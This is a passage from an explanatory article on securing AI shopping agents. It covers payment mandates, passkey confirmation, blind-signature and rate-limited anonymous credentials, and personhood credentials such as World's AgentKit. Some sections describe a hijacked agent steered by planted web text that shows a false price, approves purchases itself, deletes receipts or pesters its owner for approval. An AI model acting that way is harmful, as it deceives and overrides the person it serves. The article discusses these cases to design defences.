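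| Payment network | The amount, the card, the payee and a hash of the checkout | Which agents it has approved, and the card payments it handles |

The FIDO Alliance says that no single participant in Mastercard's system sees the full record. This seems to conflict with the specification, in which the agent creates both the merchant's part of the record and the network's, so a company that hosts the agent can see both.

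VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that merchants using Visa's system may leave the signature check to a content delivery network, a company that delivers web pages for many sites. Such a company could follow an agent from shop to shop, which would expose Maya's browsing if only her agent used that key.

### Asking Maya again

A mandate can still be valid after the reason for it has gone. According to an individual draft submitted to the IETF, Mastercard's limits don't make a purchase depend on conditions at the time. If the headliner cancels on Thursday, the ticket still has the right ID and price on Friday. Maya can withdraw the mandate, but AP2 only recommends that agents offer a way to manage active mandates. Asking her just before the purchase gives her a chance to refuse.

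Maya could confirm with a passkey. The payment firm sends her phone an unpredictable number, and the phone signs it after she unlocks the key with a fingerprint or PIN. Her fingerprint stays on the phone, and the phone uses a separate key for each site, so the keys don't link her accounts. The signature shows that somebody who could unlock the phone responded just now, but that could be a partner who knows her PIN.

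Signing an unpredictable number also doesn't show what she agreed to, so the phone has to sign a hash of the purchase as well. Blackburn and colleagues hash the payer, payee, amount, currency and fees, along with a nonce and a time limit. A tap on a push notification that reads only "Approve?" is much weaker evidence, because the tap could refer to anything.

The confirmation screen must be outside the agent's control. Otherwise, the agent could show Maya a €58 ticket while her phone signs an order for a €580 one. An agent that can operate her screen could also press "approve" itself, but a sensor would still require her finger.

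A confirmation screen run by a separate program can still mislead the user if the agent supplies its text. In an example in the AP2 documentation, the agent sends a wallet one object describing what to display, with an amount of "USD 150.00", and another containing the mandates to sign, with an amount of 15000 cents. A hijacked agent could send two that don't match. The wallet therefore has to compare them or, better, build the screen from the mandates.

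*AESP* (Wang, 2026) proposes a stricter version for agents that spend cryptocurrency. An isolated program reads the recipient and amount from the transaction rather than from the agent's description, and never signs a bare hash, from which it couldn't read those details. The program also keeps the spending records where the agent can't change them. Wang acknowledges that these guarantees no longer hold if the agent can reach the signing function by another route.

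### People who approve without reading

Even an accurate screen doesn't help if Maya ignores it. The research on this is discouraging, though much of it concerns software permissions and security warnings rather than purchases by agents. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17% paid attention to permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

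The way a program asks for confirmation may affect how people respond. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked through 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but 33% of Firefox's. The browsers differed in other ways, so the design of the warnings may explain only part of the gap.

Attackers exploit the habit of approving. Microsoft reported in 2022 that about 1% of users accept a simple login request on the first try, even when they didn't start the login. That year, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password sent repeated requests until the contractor accepted one. Microsoft later required users to type a number from the login screen into their phone. This makes accidental approval harder, but someone can still copy the number without reading anything else.

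A hijacked agent could be more persistent than the attacker at Uber, and it can ask at a busy moment and give a plausible reason. The best defence is probably to ask for confirmation rarely, so that a request stands out. Under Wang's proposal, the agent makes routine payments without asking. Unusual payments, including the first to a new recipient, go to the owner's device for review, and raising the spending limit requires biometric confirmation. Wang aims to block at least 90% of unauthorized payments automatically while stopping or questioning at most 5% of legitimate ones. The paper describes how to test this but doesn't show that the system achieves it.

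### Limits that apply to everyone

Mandates and passkeys help a seller only if the agent uses them. An agent that logs in with Maya's password uses neither, and a dishonest operator has no reason to declare its agent. The seller can still set rules for every account, whether a person or an agent is using it. It might allow one ticket per account, hold unusually large orders, send a receipt for every purchase and permit cancellation within an hour.

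The argument for this approach is that an order for fifty tickets does the same damage whether a person, an agent or a thief places it, so a rule about the order works even if the seller can't tell who placed it. The rule also protects privacy, because the seller doesn't need to know what software Maya uses or who made it. AP2 similarly limits what agents can do without requiring them to be trustworthy, although its limits depend on seeing a mandate.

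Caps limit the size of a mistake but don't prevent it, and an attacker can make many small purchases if the seller doesn't track their total. A cap that is too low would also block legitimate orders, such as a parent buying tickets for a family.

Receipts work only if the owner sees them. Under AP2, receipts go to the agent, and payment receipts also go to the payment firm and sometimes the network, but nobody has to send them to Maya. An agent that manages her email could delete a receipt before she reads it. A notification from her payment firm's app would be safer, as long as the agent can't control her phone.

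Whether an action can be undone depends on what the agent did. A seller can refund a ticket but can't make another company delete Maya's address, and if the refund comes after the concert, the seller can't resell the ticket. Free cancellation could also let touts reserve hundreds of tickets and return those they fail to sell. Maya may have trouble getting a refund too, because the seller could produce her signed mandate as evidence that she allowed the purchase. AP2 leaves the rules for such disputes to others.

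Limits on each account also fail if a tout can open fifty accounts. The seller could demand a passport from every buyer, but then Maya would have to identify herself to buy one ticket.

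## Anonymous credentials that limit agents without identifying users

A ticket seller can stop one buyer from flooding its website without learning who the buyer is, if it can count that buyer's requests. Websites usually tell visitors apart by their network addresses and by small differences between their browsers. This works badly for agents, because thousands of them may run identical software on the same AI company's servers. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) points out that if one of them attacks a site, the site may block them all, which would include Maya's agent. Cloudflare delivers and protects web pages for many sites, so it knows the problem well and has a commercial interest in solving it.

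The AI company could label its users instead. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that sites can now use a "Hashed User ID" to act on a single account behind a shared agent. But a label that never changed would link Maya's visits, just as a stable user ID does.

In 1985, the cryptographer David Chaum described a system in which a person gets a credential from an organization and later proves that she has one, but nobody can link the proof to the issuing of the credential. Chaum had already invented a tool for this, the blind signature.

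### How to sign something without seeing it

Chaum compared a blind signature to signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The signer signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto a slip of paper inside. The owner then opens the envelope and takes out a signed slip that the signer has never seen.

A common digital version uses RSA, a widely used signature method. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by n (written "mod n"). Maya's software picks a random value k, hashes it to get a number m, and obtains a signature on m as follows:

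1. Blinding: her software picks a random number r and sends the issuer b = m · rᵉ mod n.
2. Signing: the issuer returns s = bᵈ mod n. This equals mᵈ · r mod n, because raising rᵉ to the power d gives back r.
3. Unblinding: her software divides by r, which leaves σ = mᵈ mod n. This is an ordinary RSA signature on m.
4. Checking: anyone can confirm that σᵉ mod n = m.

As an example with small numbers, let n = 55, e = 3, d = 27, m = 9 and r = 2. Maya's software computes 9 × 2³ = 72 and sends the remainder after dividing by 55, which is 17. The issuer computes 17²⁷ mod 55 and returns the result, 8. Her software divides 8 by 2 to get the signature, 4. A website can check the signature by computing 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 9, the value of m.

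The issuer has seen only 17 and 8. If it later comes across the pair 9 and 4, it can't tell that they came from this exchange, since a different r could have turned some other message into 17. More computing power wouldn't help, because the numbers it saw don't contain the answer. (A real n has more than 600 digits, which keeps outsiders from working out d.)

### Privacy Pass

Privacy Pass is an IETF standard that turns blind signatures into tokens for websites. Cloudflare has supported it since 2019 and handles billions of tokens a day, mainly for services that hide their users' network addresses, according to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026).

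For agents, the AI company would act as the attester, which vouches that a client meets some policy. Maya logs in, and the company lets her agent have, say, 100 tokens an hour. The agent generates 100 random values, and an issuer signs them blindly. Each token is a pair (k, σ), where k is the random value and σ is its signature. The agent sends one token with each request, and the website checks the signature and looks up k, called the nullifier, in a list of values it has already seen. The AI company has a reason to enforce the limit, since an issuer could stop trusting it if it lets users have too many tokens.

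This design suits a person who occasionally wants to skip a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that sites use to keep out bots. It is less suitable for an agent that makes many requests, because every token needs its own blind signature. A signature takes 256 bytes in each direction, so getting tokens for a thousand requests takes about 500 KB of traffic.

The agent also can't safely show the same token to two sites. Both would see the same k, and they could compare lists and find that they had the same visitor. The agent therefore needs separate tokens for each site, and a limit of 100 tokens an hour covers all the sites together. These tokens can't express a rule such as "100 requests an hour at each site".

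No one can cancel a token either. If Maya's agent starts attacking the seller with its tenth request, the seller can refuse that request, but the agent still has 90 tokens that look just like everyone else's.

### ARC: one credential, many visits

Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC) address the first two problems. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) describes a credential that a client can present up to a fixed number of times, N, without anyone being able to link the presentations to one another or to when the credential was issued.

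In simplified form, the credential contains a secret x that only Maya's agent knows. For each request, the agent picks an unused number i between 1 and N and computes

tag = F(x, site, i)

where F is a function whose results look random to anybody who doesn't know x. The agent sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that it used the secret from a valid credential. If it uses the same i twice at one site, the two tags match and the site refuses the second. The site also refuses any i above N, so the agent can make at most N requests there.

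A second site gets tags from the same credential that are unrelated to the first site's, so Maya's agent can get its credential in the morning and decide in the afternoon which sellers to visit. It can also send several requests at once, because each request has its own number.

If the site can see i, an agent that counts upwards from 1 reveals how many requests it has made. Even if the agent picks numbers at random, two requests with the same i and different tags must come from different credentials, which helps a site tell visitors apart. To hide i, the agent must also prove that i is in the permitted range. The IETF's Privacy Pass working group discussed both revealing and hiding i in July 2025, according to its minutes (Trouton, 2025, *IETF 123 privacy pass notes*).

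ARC has no way to cancel a credential after it is issued, so an agent that misbehaves can still make N requests at any site that accepts the credential.

### ACT: a balance that nobody else can read

*Anonymous Credit Tokens* (Schlesinger and Katz, 2026) specifies ACT, a credential that works more like a prepaid card. It contains a balance that the site can lower but can't read. Suppose Maya's agent has 13 credits and a search uses 4. The agent has to prove that it has at least 4 credits without revealing that it has 13, because an unusual balance could identify it.

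It does this by proving that the balance after payment, 9, isn't negative. That takes some care, because the cryptography works with remainders. If the agent had only 3 credits, 3 − 4 would come out as an enormous positive number instead of −1. So the agent proves that the new balance is small enough to write with four binary digits:

13 − 4 = 9 = (8 × 1) + (4 × 0) + (2 × 0) + (1 × 1)

The agent sends each digit in a commitment, which the site can't read and the agent can't change. The agent then proves that each of the digits b₃, b₂, b₁ and b₀ is 0 or 1, meaning that b × (b − 1) = 0 for each one. It also proves that 8b₃ + 4b₂ + 2b₁ + b₀ equals the old balance minus 4. Four binary digits can make only the numbers from 0 to 15, so an agent with 3 credits couldn't find digits that make −1. This is called a range proof, and it gets longer as the largest permitted balance grows. A limit of 1,000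 credits takes ten digits.

The site then adds the old credential's nullifier to its list of spent nullifiers and issues a new credential with a new nullifier. It subtracts the 4 credits without opening the sealed balance.

Because the site reissues the credential after every request, it can respond to how the agent behaves. It might deduct 1 credit for an ordinary search and 50 for something that looks like an attack, or refuse to issue a replacement. The site's records don't link the requests, but the credential's balance reflects all of them. But the agent has to wait for each new credential before making its next request.

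ARC and ACT both require the issuer's private key to check a credential as well as to make one, so a site can accept credentials only from an issuer that shares its key. For example, only sites that use Cloudflare could accept a credential from Cloudflare.

### What a thousand requests cost

Cloudflare timed each operation in its own implementations in October 2025. The table uses those timings to calculate the computing time for 1,000 requests. VOPRF tokens, another single-use token in Privacy Pass, are faster than RSA tokens, but checking them also requires the issuer's private key.

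| Method | Server time to issue | Server time to check | Total | Data exchanged to issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind RSA | 2,690 ms | 37 ms | 2.7 s | 512 KB |
| VOPRF tokens | 99 ms | 57 ms | 0.16 s | 64 KB |
| ARC | 1.3 ms | 740 ms | 0.74 s | 0.7 KB |
| ACT | 0.3 ms | 1,785 ms | 1.8 s | 0.3 KB |

ARC takes less total server time than Blind RSA but almost five times as long as VOPRF tokens. Cloudflare acknowledges that issuing and checking single-use tokens currently takes a server less computation than checking ARC credentials. ARC also puts more of the work on the site that accepts the credentials. The site spends 740 milliseconds with ARC but only 37 milliseconds when it relies on another issuer's Blind RSA tokens, because the issuer does nearly all the work.

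ARC is useful because the agent contacts the issuer only once. If Maya's agent may make up to 1,000 requests at each of ten sellers, it needs 10,000 VOPRF tokens, or has to request more each time it finds a new seller. With ARC, it needs one credential, which it gets in an exchange of less than a kilobyte. Checking each request takes under a millisecond, which hardly matters to a shop that expects a few dozen requests per customer.

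ACT is harder to justify on efficiency, because a thousand requests would take about 2 MB of traffic and more than two seconds of computing on the agent's side. A site would choose it for its adjustable balance.

### Why the IETF dropped ARC

On 22 July 2026, the Privacy Pass working group stopped work on ARC. According to the document history of *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group stopped because it couldn't develop an attractive version whose presentations would stay unlinkable against a quantum computer. The draft expired on 3 September.

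No quantum computer can break these protocols yet, but unlinkability has to hold against future ones too. A site could store this year's ARC presentations and link them in fifteen years, when a powerful enough quantum computer exists. Forgery is less urgent, because an attacker can't use a future machine to forge a credential today. Blind RSA tokens would remain unlinkable because the issuer never receives the information it would need to link a token to its owner, though a quantum computer could forge new tokens.

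Cloudflare wrote in a survey of quantum-resistant anonymous credentials that the field was close to a practical solution. The working group has now decided to look for one among the alternatives to Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC). Cloudflare's *The post-quantum future of web privacy* (2026) still focused on the threat from quantum computers in November.

ACT is now part of a newer project. At a workshop in London in May 2026, engineers discussed how a site could reuse the trust a visitor has earned elsewhere. Schlesinger (2026) told the W3C's anti-fraud group that they considered AI agents in browsers part of the same problem. *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026) names Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft as the companies behind the effort, then known as PACT. The workshop produced an architecture called Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements,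 or MoLE.

### Anonymous bot authentication

Rate limits are useful only if a client can't get around them by asking for another credential. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (April 2026), Rescorla and Barnes proposed a way to prevent this without identifying the client. Their proposal is meant for crawlers and other web bots as well as personal agents. They worry that if every bot had to identify itself, a government site could block one that tracks police activity, and a housing site could block one that looks for discrimination.

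Their April design works in four steps:

1. The agent registers with an attester, which checks that it meets a published policy. The attester might require a registered company or a payment of $100. It then signs an attestation, which is an ordinary signed credential.
2. When the agent first visits a site, it proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid attestation. The site learns which attester signed it but not whose it is.
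3. The agent also sends a nullifier, and the proof shows that it computed the nullifier correctly.
4. If the site hasn't seen this nullifier before, it issues an ARC credential, and the agent uses that for its later requests.

The nullifier depends on the site and the date:

nullifier = F(secret, site's domain name ‖ time window)

Suppose the window is a week and the ARC credential allows 200 requests. If Maya's agent asks seller A for a second credential on Thursday, it has to send the same nullifier it sent on Monday, and the seller refuses. Seller B gets an unrelated value, so the two sellers can't match their records. Next week both values change. The attester must not know the secret, or it could compute the nullifiers and help a site recognize its clients.

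The agent makes only one general zero-knowledge proof about a signed document per site and window, because such a proof takes far more computing than an ARC presentation. ARC's shared key isn't a problem, since each site issues credentials for its own use.

Rescorla and Barnes renewed the April draft on 19 July 2026, extending its expiry date from 10 October 2026 to 20 January 2027. The new version replaces ARC with ACT and adopts the structure of MoLE, in which attesters are called anchors and the party that controls access to a site is called a moderator. The steps are otherwise much the same.

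*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) adds that a site should learn only that one of the attesters it accepts has vouched for the client, not which one. In one method, the attester uses a blind signature to sign a nullifier it can't see, and the client later proves that the signature matches one of the keys on the site's list. However, the client needs a new signature for each site, which is awkward for an agent that visits hundreds.

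The designs are unfinished and don't yet work together. In the companion draft by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, *MoLE Protocols* (2026), the nullifier for reusable attestations depends on the secret and the time window but apparently not on the site. Rescorla and Barnes point out that this might prevent an agent from using one attestation at several sites. Two sellers that Maya's agent visited in the same week would receive the same nullifier and could use it to link the visits. Rescorla and Barnes also warn that their own proposal "has not yet seen significant security analysis".

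### Blocking someone the site can't recognize

A site that can't recognize visitors can't keep a list of banned ones. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their system doesn't let a site keep lists of named bots to allow or deny, or audit what an individual bot has done. Some attacks also become harder to notice. For example, an agent that tries one stolen password per visit looks like many agents that each entered one wrong password.

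Cloudflare suggested a partial remedy for ARC. The agent would have to hand over a single-use token with every presentation, and a site could cut off a misbehaving agent by withholding the next token. But the agent would then lose access to every site that accepts the credential, including sites that don't object to what it did. The site would also have to judge the agent from one request, although many attacks become visible only over a long series of requests.

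ACT handles this better because a site can deduct a few credits for each suspicious request. An agent that keeps trying passwords runs out of credits without anyone having to link its attempts. If the site wrongly suspects an agent, the agent loses a few credits instead of its access. However, the agent may have no way to contest the deduction, since it can't refer to its earlier visits without linking them.

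Revocation is also a problem for the owner. If a thief copies the credentials from Maya's agent, she can't ask the seller to cancel them, because the seller doesn't know which ones are hers. She can ask the attester not to vouch for her agent again until she has secured it, but the stolen credentials work until they expire or run out. With ACT, each version of the credential works only once, so if the thief uses it first, the seller will reject her copy and she will at least notice.

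Sites also can't tell the attester which of its clients caused trouble. Schlesinger and colleagues want to let sites measure the rate of abuse from each attester's clients as a group, but they haven't written that part of the architecture yet.

Clients can exceed their individual limits by sharing credentials. Suppose two agents are each allowed 200 requests a week at every site, and one reads only news while the other visits only ticket sellers. If the first lends its credentials to the second, the second can make 400 requests a week at each seller. Anonymity makes this less risky for the lender, because nobody can trace the misuse back to it.

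Someone who can get several attestations can exceed the limit without a partner. Schlesinger and colleagues give the total number of requests as X × E, where X is the number of requests a client can make before a site cuts it off and E is the number of attestations it holds. A tout with fifty attestations and 20 requests on each would have 1,000 requests. The limit therefore depends on how well the attester's registration check stops one person from getting several attestations.

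### Ways to shrink the crowd

Maya's anonymity set is everyone whose credentials look the same as hers to the site. A dishonest attester can shrink it to one by signing her attestation with a key that it uses for nobody else. Her agent's proof is still valid, but it shows which key signed the attestation, so a site that works with the attester recognizes her. Rescorla and Barnes mention this attack and recommend having some way to check that all clients see the same keys. For instance, an independent party could publish the attester's current keys, and Maya's agent would refuse any key that wasn't on the list.

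Hiding the attester within a group doesn't help if the site can choose the group. Suppose a site accepts attesters A, B and C. It asks Maya's agent to prove that either A or B has vouched for it, and then that either A or C has. If the agent can give the first proof but not the second, its attester is B. A site could also fill its list with attesters that don't exist. If eighteen of the twenty attesters on a list were fake, the agent would be hidden only among the clients of the other two.

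In ACT, the site sets each customer's starting balance and could use it to identify them. A seller could give Maya 17 credits and every other customer a different number. On a later visit, it could have her agent spend 1 credit at a time until none were left, and the count would reveal who she was. Schlesinger and colleagues describe this attack and say that clients should limit how many times they present credentials in one visit. Under such a limit, Maya's agent would refuse some requests even though the site may have an innocent reason for making them.

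Timing can also link her visits to the two companies. If her agent fetches an attestation from her AI company at 10:00:01 and a new visitor presents one to the seller at 10:00:02, the companies can guess that both are the same person. An agent can avoid this by collecting attestations in advance. Short time windows let sites discard old nullifiers sooner, but they also weaken privacy by dividing clients into smaller groups, since each attestation belongs to a particular window.

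Most of these defences have to be built into the agent's software, because Maya can't inspect keys or count the other members of her group. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that the vendor could stop clients from using an attester or a site's credentials until enough people have them. Maya would then depend on the vendor, which may also be the company that vouches for her.

### Who gets to vouch

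Clients have an awkward incentive to use large attesters, which hide each client among more others and save them the trouble of registering elsewhere. Rescorla and Barnes regard a small number of attesters as the simplest way to let an agent use most of the web, and they say the worst outcome would be agents constantly having to register with new ones. They also expect that a large content delivery network could act as its own attester but a small site couldn't, because agents wouldn't bother to register with it.

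The few companies that did the vouching would have a lot of power. If they all refused a client, it would be shut out of much of the web without any site having decided to block it. Schlesinger and colleagues try to spread the power by letting each site choose its own attesters, and by hiding which one a client used so that sites can't favour the clients of a big company. The three, who work at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, acknowledge that the parties controlling access still benefit from scale, since a company that sees more traffic can judge behaviour better.

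Cloudflare describes access to the web as a choice of two out of three properties: decentralization, anonymity and accountability. A login makes people accountable but ends their anonymity. Anonymous credentials aim for anonymity and accountability, which probably requires someone to set and enforce rules. Cloudflare insists that the open web must also stay decentralized, but admits that it doesn't fully know how to achieve this.

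Cloudflare also acknowledges a danger in what it is building. A system that can prove that a client solved a puzzle can just as easily prove that the client has an Apple or Google account or runs on an approved device. Sites might then demand such proofs and shut out people with old phones or unusual software. Cloudflare proposes testing whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser and still get access to the web. It says "we should stop" if approval from particular manufacturers becomes the only way in.

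Cloudflare says it is going ahead because sites already demand accounts and block shared networks, and because the alternative is more fingerprinting. This is a good reason to prefer anonymous credentials to fingerprinting, which tracks people without asking them, but it does little for someone whom no attester will accept.

### What the seller still doesn't know

An anonymous credential proves that an attester the site accepts has vouched for the client, and that the client hasn't used up its allowed requests. It doesn't prove that anyone permitted a particular action. When Maya's agent presents one, the seller doesn't learn whether she lives in Utrecht, wants to attend this concert or agreed to pay €58. Schlesinger and colleagues leave detailed authorization rules out of their architecture, and they note that a credential doesn't entitle a client to admission.

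Planted text can therefore hijack an agent without affecting its credentials. In one arrangement that Schlesinger and colleagues describe, the agent uses its owner's credential, and the site can't tell from the credential whether the person or the agent made the request. If the agent misbehaves, the owner loses standing at that site. This gives Maya a reason to choose her agent carefully, but text planted on somebody else's web page could also leave her unable to buy a ticket herself.

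To complete the purchase, she still needs something like the signed mandates described earlier. Those contain a payment reference and possibly a key the seller has seen before, so she may lose much of her anonymity at checkout. The credential protects her earlier browsing, when her agent compares sellers, looks at concerts she decides against, and perhaps leaves without buying anything.

The nullifier nearly solves the one-ticket problem. If the seller made the time window last for the whole sale and allowed one ticket per nullifier, each attestation would be good for one ticket, and the seller wouldn't need the buyer's name. But the tout with fifty attestations could still buy fifty tickets. To stop him, the attester would have to make sure that each person gets only one attestation.

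## Proof of personhood and agents backed by a verified human

Personhood credentials could stop the tout from collecting fifty attestations. Each credential shows that its holder is a real person with no other credential from the same issuer, without revealing who they are.

Researchers from many organizations proposed personhood credentials in 2024. They expected AI to let one operator pose as thousands of people, and they thought the usual defences would fail. AI systems can solve CAPTCHAs and fake a selfie with a driving licence. Anyone can get several phone numbers or email addresses, so two accounts with different numbers may belong to one person. Passport checks are harder to cheat, but they reveal far more personal information than a site needs.

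### One credential per person from each issuer

One of the proposal's two basic requirements is a limit on credentials. An issuer must check at enrolment whether the applicant already has one of its credentials. The credential must also expire, or its holder must periodically prove that she is the person who enrolled, so that a stolen or borrowed credential doesn't work for ever.

The other requirement is unlinkability. Maya uses a different pseudonym at each service, and the issuer doesn't learn where she uses her credential. Services must be unable to match her pseudonyms even if they and the issuer pool their records. A login provider can't offer this because it creates all of her identifiers.

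The researchers apply the limit to each issuer separately so that no single body controls everyone's access. If there were only one issuer, a person it turned away would have nowhere else to go. But if people could get unlimited credentials, one person could still pose as many people. With several issuers and one credential from each, a person can have a few pseudonyms but not thousands.

This compromise suits a social network better than a ticket sale. A troll with five accounts does much less damage than one with five thousand. But if Maya's seller accepts five issuers, anyone who enrols with all of them can buy five tickets. The seller can enforce a strict limit only by accepting a single issuer, and then every buyer has to enrol with that issuer.

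### Checking that nobody enrols twice

An issuer can rely on existing identity documents. Many passports contain a chip with signed data that software can check. The issuer can record which passport numbers people have used to enroll without recording which credential each person received. It could then detect a second application with the same passport, but it could not trace a credential to its holder. However, about 850 million people have no official identity document, and a person with two passports might get two credentials.

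The issuer can instead scan a fingerprint, palm or iris and compare it with those of earlier applicants. Nearly everyone has a body part that a scanner can measure. However, the issuer has to keep some data from each scan to compare with later ones, and applicants have to trust a device they can't inspect.

A third method is to have existing members vouch for new ones. Vouching can show that a person exists, but it is weaker evidence that she hasn't joined before. If her colleagues don't know her football teammates, for example, she could get one credential through each group.

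The researchers disagreed about which method to prefer. They also pointed out a conflict between protecting privacy and replacing lost credentials. If the issuer keeps no record of which credential is Maya's, it can't tell which one to cancel when she loses her phone. If it replaces lost credentials too readily, people can collect several by pretending to lose them. Credentials that expire quickly reduce both problems, since Maya would soon need a new one anyway and an old one would soon stop working.

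### Vouching for an agent

The proposal lets people use their credentials to vouch for AI agents. In one of its examples, a second-hand marketplace lets agents post listings and negotiate, but some of them claim to represent users who don't exist. The marketplace therefore asks each agent for evidence that a real person is behind it, without asking who the person is.

If an agent cheats other users and its owner doesn't put things right, the marketplace can suspend the owner's right to vouch for agents. The marketplace can also detect that several agents have the same owner. Detecting this would help against a buyer who sends ten agents with absurdly low offers to convince a seller that her bicycle is worth little.

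The researchers argue that the system could work even if it were voluntary. People with honest agents would have a reason to vouch for them, so other users would start to distrust agents that nobody vouched for. This depends on honest people being able to get a credential easily. Where they can't, other users would distrust their agents as much as a scammer's.

The marketplace also can't impose any penalty beyond a suspension. Somebody who loses money to an agent may want to sue its owner, but the researchers acknowledge that a personhood credential doesn't identify the owner. A site also can't easily tell when a person has let an agent take over. A dating site could forbid its verified members to delegate their conversations, but it would have to detect violations from members' behaviour, such as being online at all hours.

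According to the proposal, people would sell verified accounts. Companies already pay people a fraction of a cent to solve a CAPTCHA for a bot. If one credential could verify any number of accounts, people would verify accounts in bulk and hand them over to AI systems. Limiting the number of accounts per credential makes this more expensive, because the buyer has to find a new person each time a credential reaches its limit.

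### Objections to the idea

The proposal responds to several objections that security researchers and civil liberties groups raised while it was being written. One is that people may speak less freely if they suspect that a credential links their posts to their names. The proposal says that the credential contains no legal identity, but acknowledges that this helps only if people believe it. It also acknowledges that sites could still track users through their browsers, and that a hostile government could silence dissidents by denying them credentials.

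Another objection is that the issuers would become too powerful. The researchers suggest having several issuers, publishing the software, and letting outside auditors check what data each issuer keeps. An audit may also be the only way to catch an issuer that cheats by creating credentials for people who don't exist, since the credentials are anonymous and a ticket seller could not tell the fake ones from real ones.

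These replies describe how a good system would work, but they don't show that anyone has built one. The researchers declined to judge whether existing systems met their requirements. The largest of those systems has since begun to vouch for agents.

### How World makes a proof for one site

World, formerly Worldcoin, is an identity network co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The company Tools for Humanity develops its technology. World had about 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and reported nearly 18 million verified people in March 2026, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. The 2026 figure is roughly one in 450 people worldwide.

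People can verify themselves to World with a selfie, a government identity document, or an iris scan by a device called an Orb. Each company that uses World decides which of these to require, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). The choice matters to a ticket seller because AI is getting better at faking selfies. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) reports that World released its identity app in more than 150 countries in October, but that its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb.

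After the scan, Maya has a private key that belongs to her World ID. Worldcoin describes the next steps in its 2025 documentation. When a site asks for proof, the app on her phone makes a zero-knowledge proof with this key and sends it along with a nullifier, which works much like those in the anonymous credentials described earlier. In simplified form,

nullifier = F(private key, application, action)

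where the application is the site and the action is a label that the site picks, such as "buy a ticket for 12 December". If Maya tries the same action again, her phone produces the same nullifier, as Nethermind's *Nullifier Tracking* points out. The default is one verification per person for each action, but the site can allow more, according to Worldcoin's *Technical Reference*. A seller could therefore let each buyer have four tickets for a family.

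The label also determines whether the seller can tell that the same person went to two concerts. It can't if it uses a new label for each concert, but with one label for the whole season, it can build a list of Maya's concerts. Her phone could warn her about this tracking only if the label were clear.

Unlinkability also has a drawback for sellers. If two sellers offer tickets to the same concert, Maya can buy one from each, because her nullifiers at the two sites are unrelated. To enforce a single limit, the sellers would have to share one application and one label, which would let them match their buyers for that concert.

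World's older credentials were tied to the device a person enrolled with, so losing the phone was a serious problem. Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations* reports that accounts now work on several devices and let users replace keys and recover access. It also describes the new nullifiers as single-use. For a one-ticket rule, this has to mean that the seller accepts each nullifier only once, because if Maya's phone produced an unrelated nullifier at every attempt, the seller would not notice her second purchase.

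### How AgentKit passes the proof to an agent

World launched a beta of AgentKit in March 2026, a set of software tools that let an agent show that a verified person is behind it. AgentKit works with x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase and Cloudflare developed for agents. A website that uses x402 replies to an agent's request with a demand for payment, and AgentKit lets the agent ask for free or cheaper access.

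The procedure combines the steps in Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* and Worldcoin's *Using AgentKit as an Agent*:

1. Maya has her iris scanned at an Orb.
2. She gives her agent a cryptocurrency wallet, which is a pair of keys with a public address. She confirms with her World ID that the wallet is hers, and AgentBook, a program on World's blockchain, records the wallet's address next to an anonymous identifier for her.
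3. When the agent visits a site, the site sends a challenge containing its own address, the time and a nonce.
4. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet's private key and sends back the signature.
5. The site checks the signature, looks up the wallet in AgentBook and finds Maya's anonymous identifier.
6. The site checks how often it has already served that identifier and decides what to offer.

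The challenge expires after five minutes by default. The nonce and the site's address protect it against replay, as in other signed requests. Worldcoin advises developers to have ordinary code check for the AgentKit option before paying, rather than rely on the language model to do it.

Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how a site can set a limit per person instead of per agent. Exa, a search service for AI systems, gives each verified person 100 free requests a month. If one of Maya's two agents makes 70 requests, the other has 30 left. A person can register many agents, as Quartz notes, but adding more doesn't raise the limit. After the hundredth request, the agent has to pay.

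Different pieces of information end up in different places:

| Place | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Maya's World ID app | The private key that makes proofs about her |
| Her agent | Its wallet's private key |
| AgentBook, on the blockchain | The wallet's address and Maya's anonymous identifier |
| The site | The wallet's address, the identifier and the number of uses |

Maya's phone makes a World ID proof only when she registers the wallet. After that, the agent signs with its own key at each site, so it can work while Maya is asleep. But this also changes what a site can conclude and how easily sites can track her.

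### A sale limited to one per person

When World opened AgentKit to more users in June 2026, it tried out a sale much like Maya's, offering 500 hats through an online shop, one to each verified person. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans behind AI* describes how agents used Exa to find the shop, applied a discount and placed the orders. Buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed all 500 hats, and nobody got an extra one by creating more agents.

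In *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0*, a buyer in Kyoto reports that their agent proved it had a verified person behind it. The shop took the full $100 off the hat's price and delivered it for free.

The sale shows that the count works across agents, but it is weaker evidence that the count stops touts. The shop could tell that 500 different World IDs had claimed hats, but not whether somebody had paid some of those people to claim one. A promotional hat also attracts fewer touts than a sold-out concert.

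The buyers did not stay anonymous either, because the shop needed a delivery address for each hat. A ticket seller can avoid needing an address by sending the ticket to an app, although the payment may still identify the buyer.

### Copied, lent and sold keys

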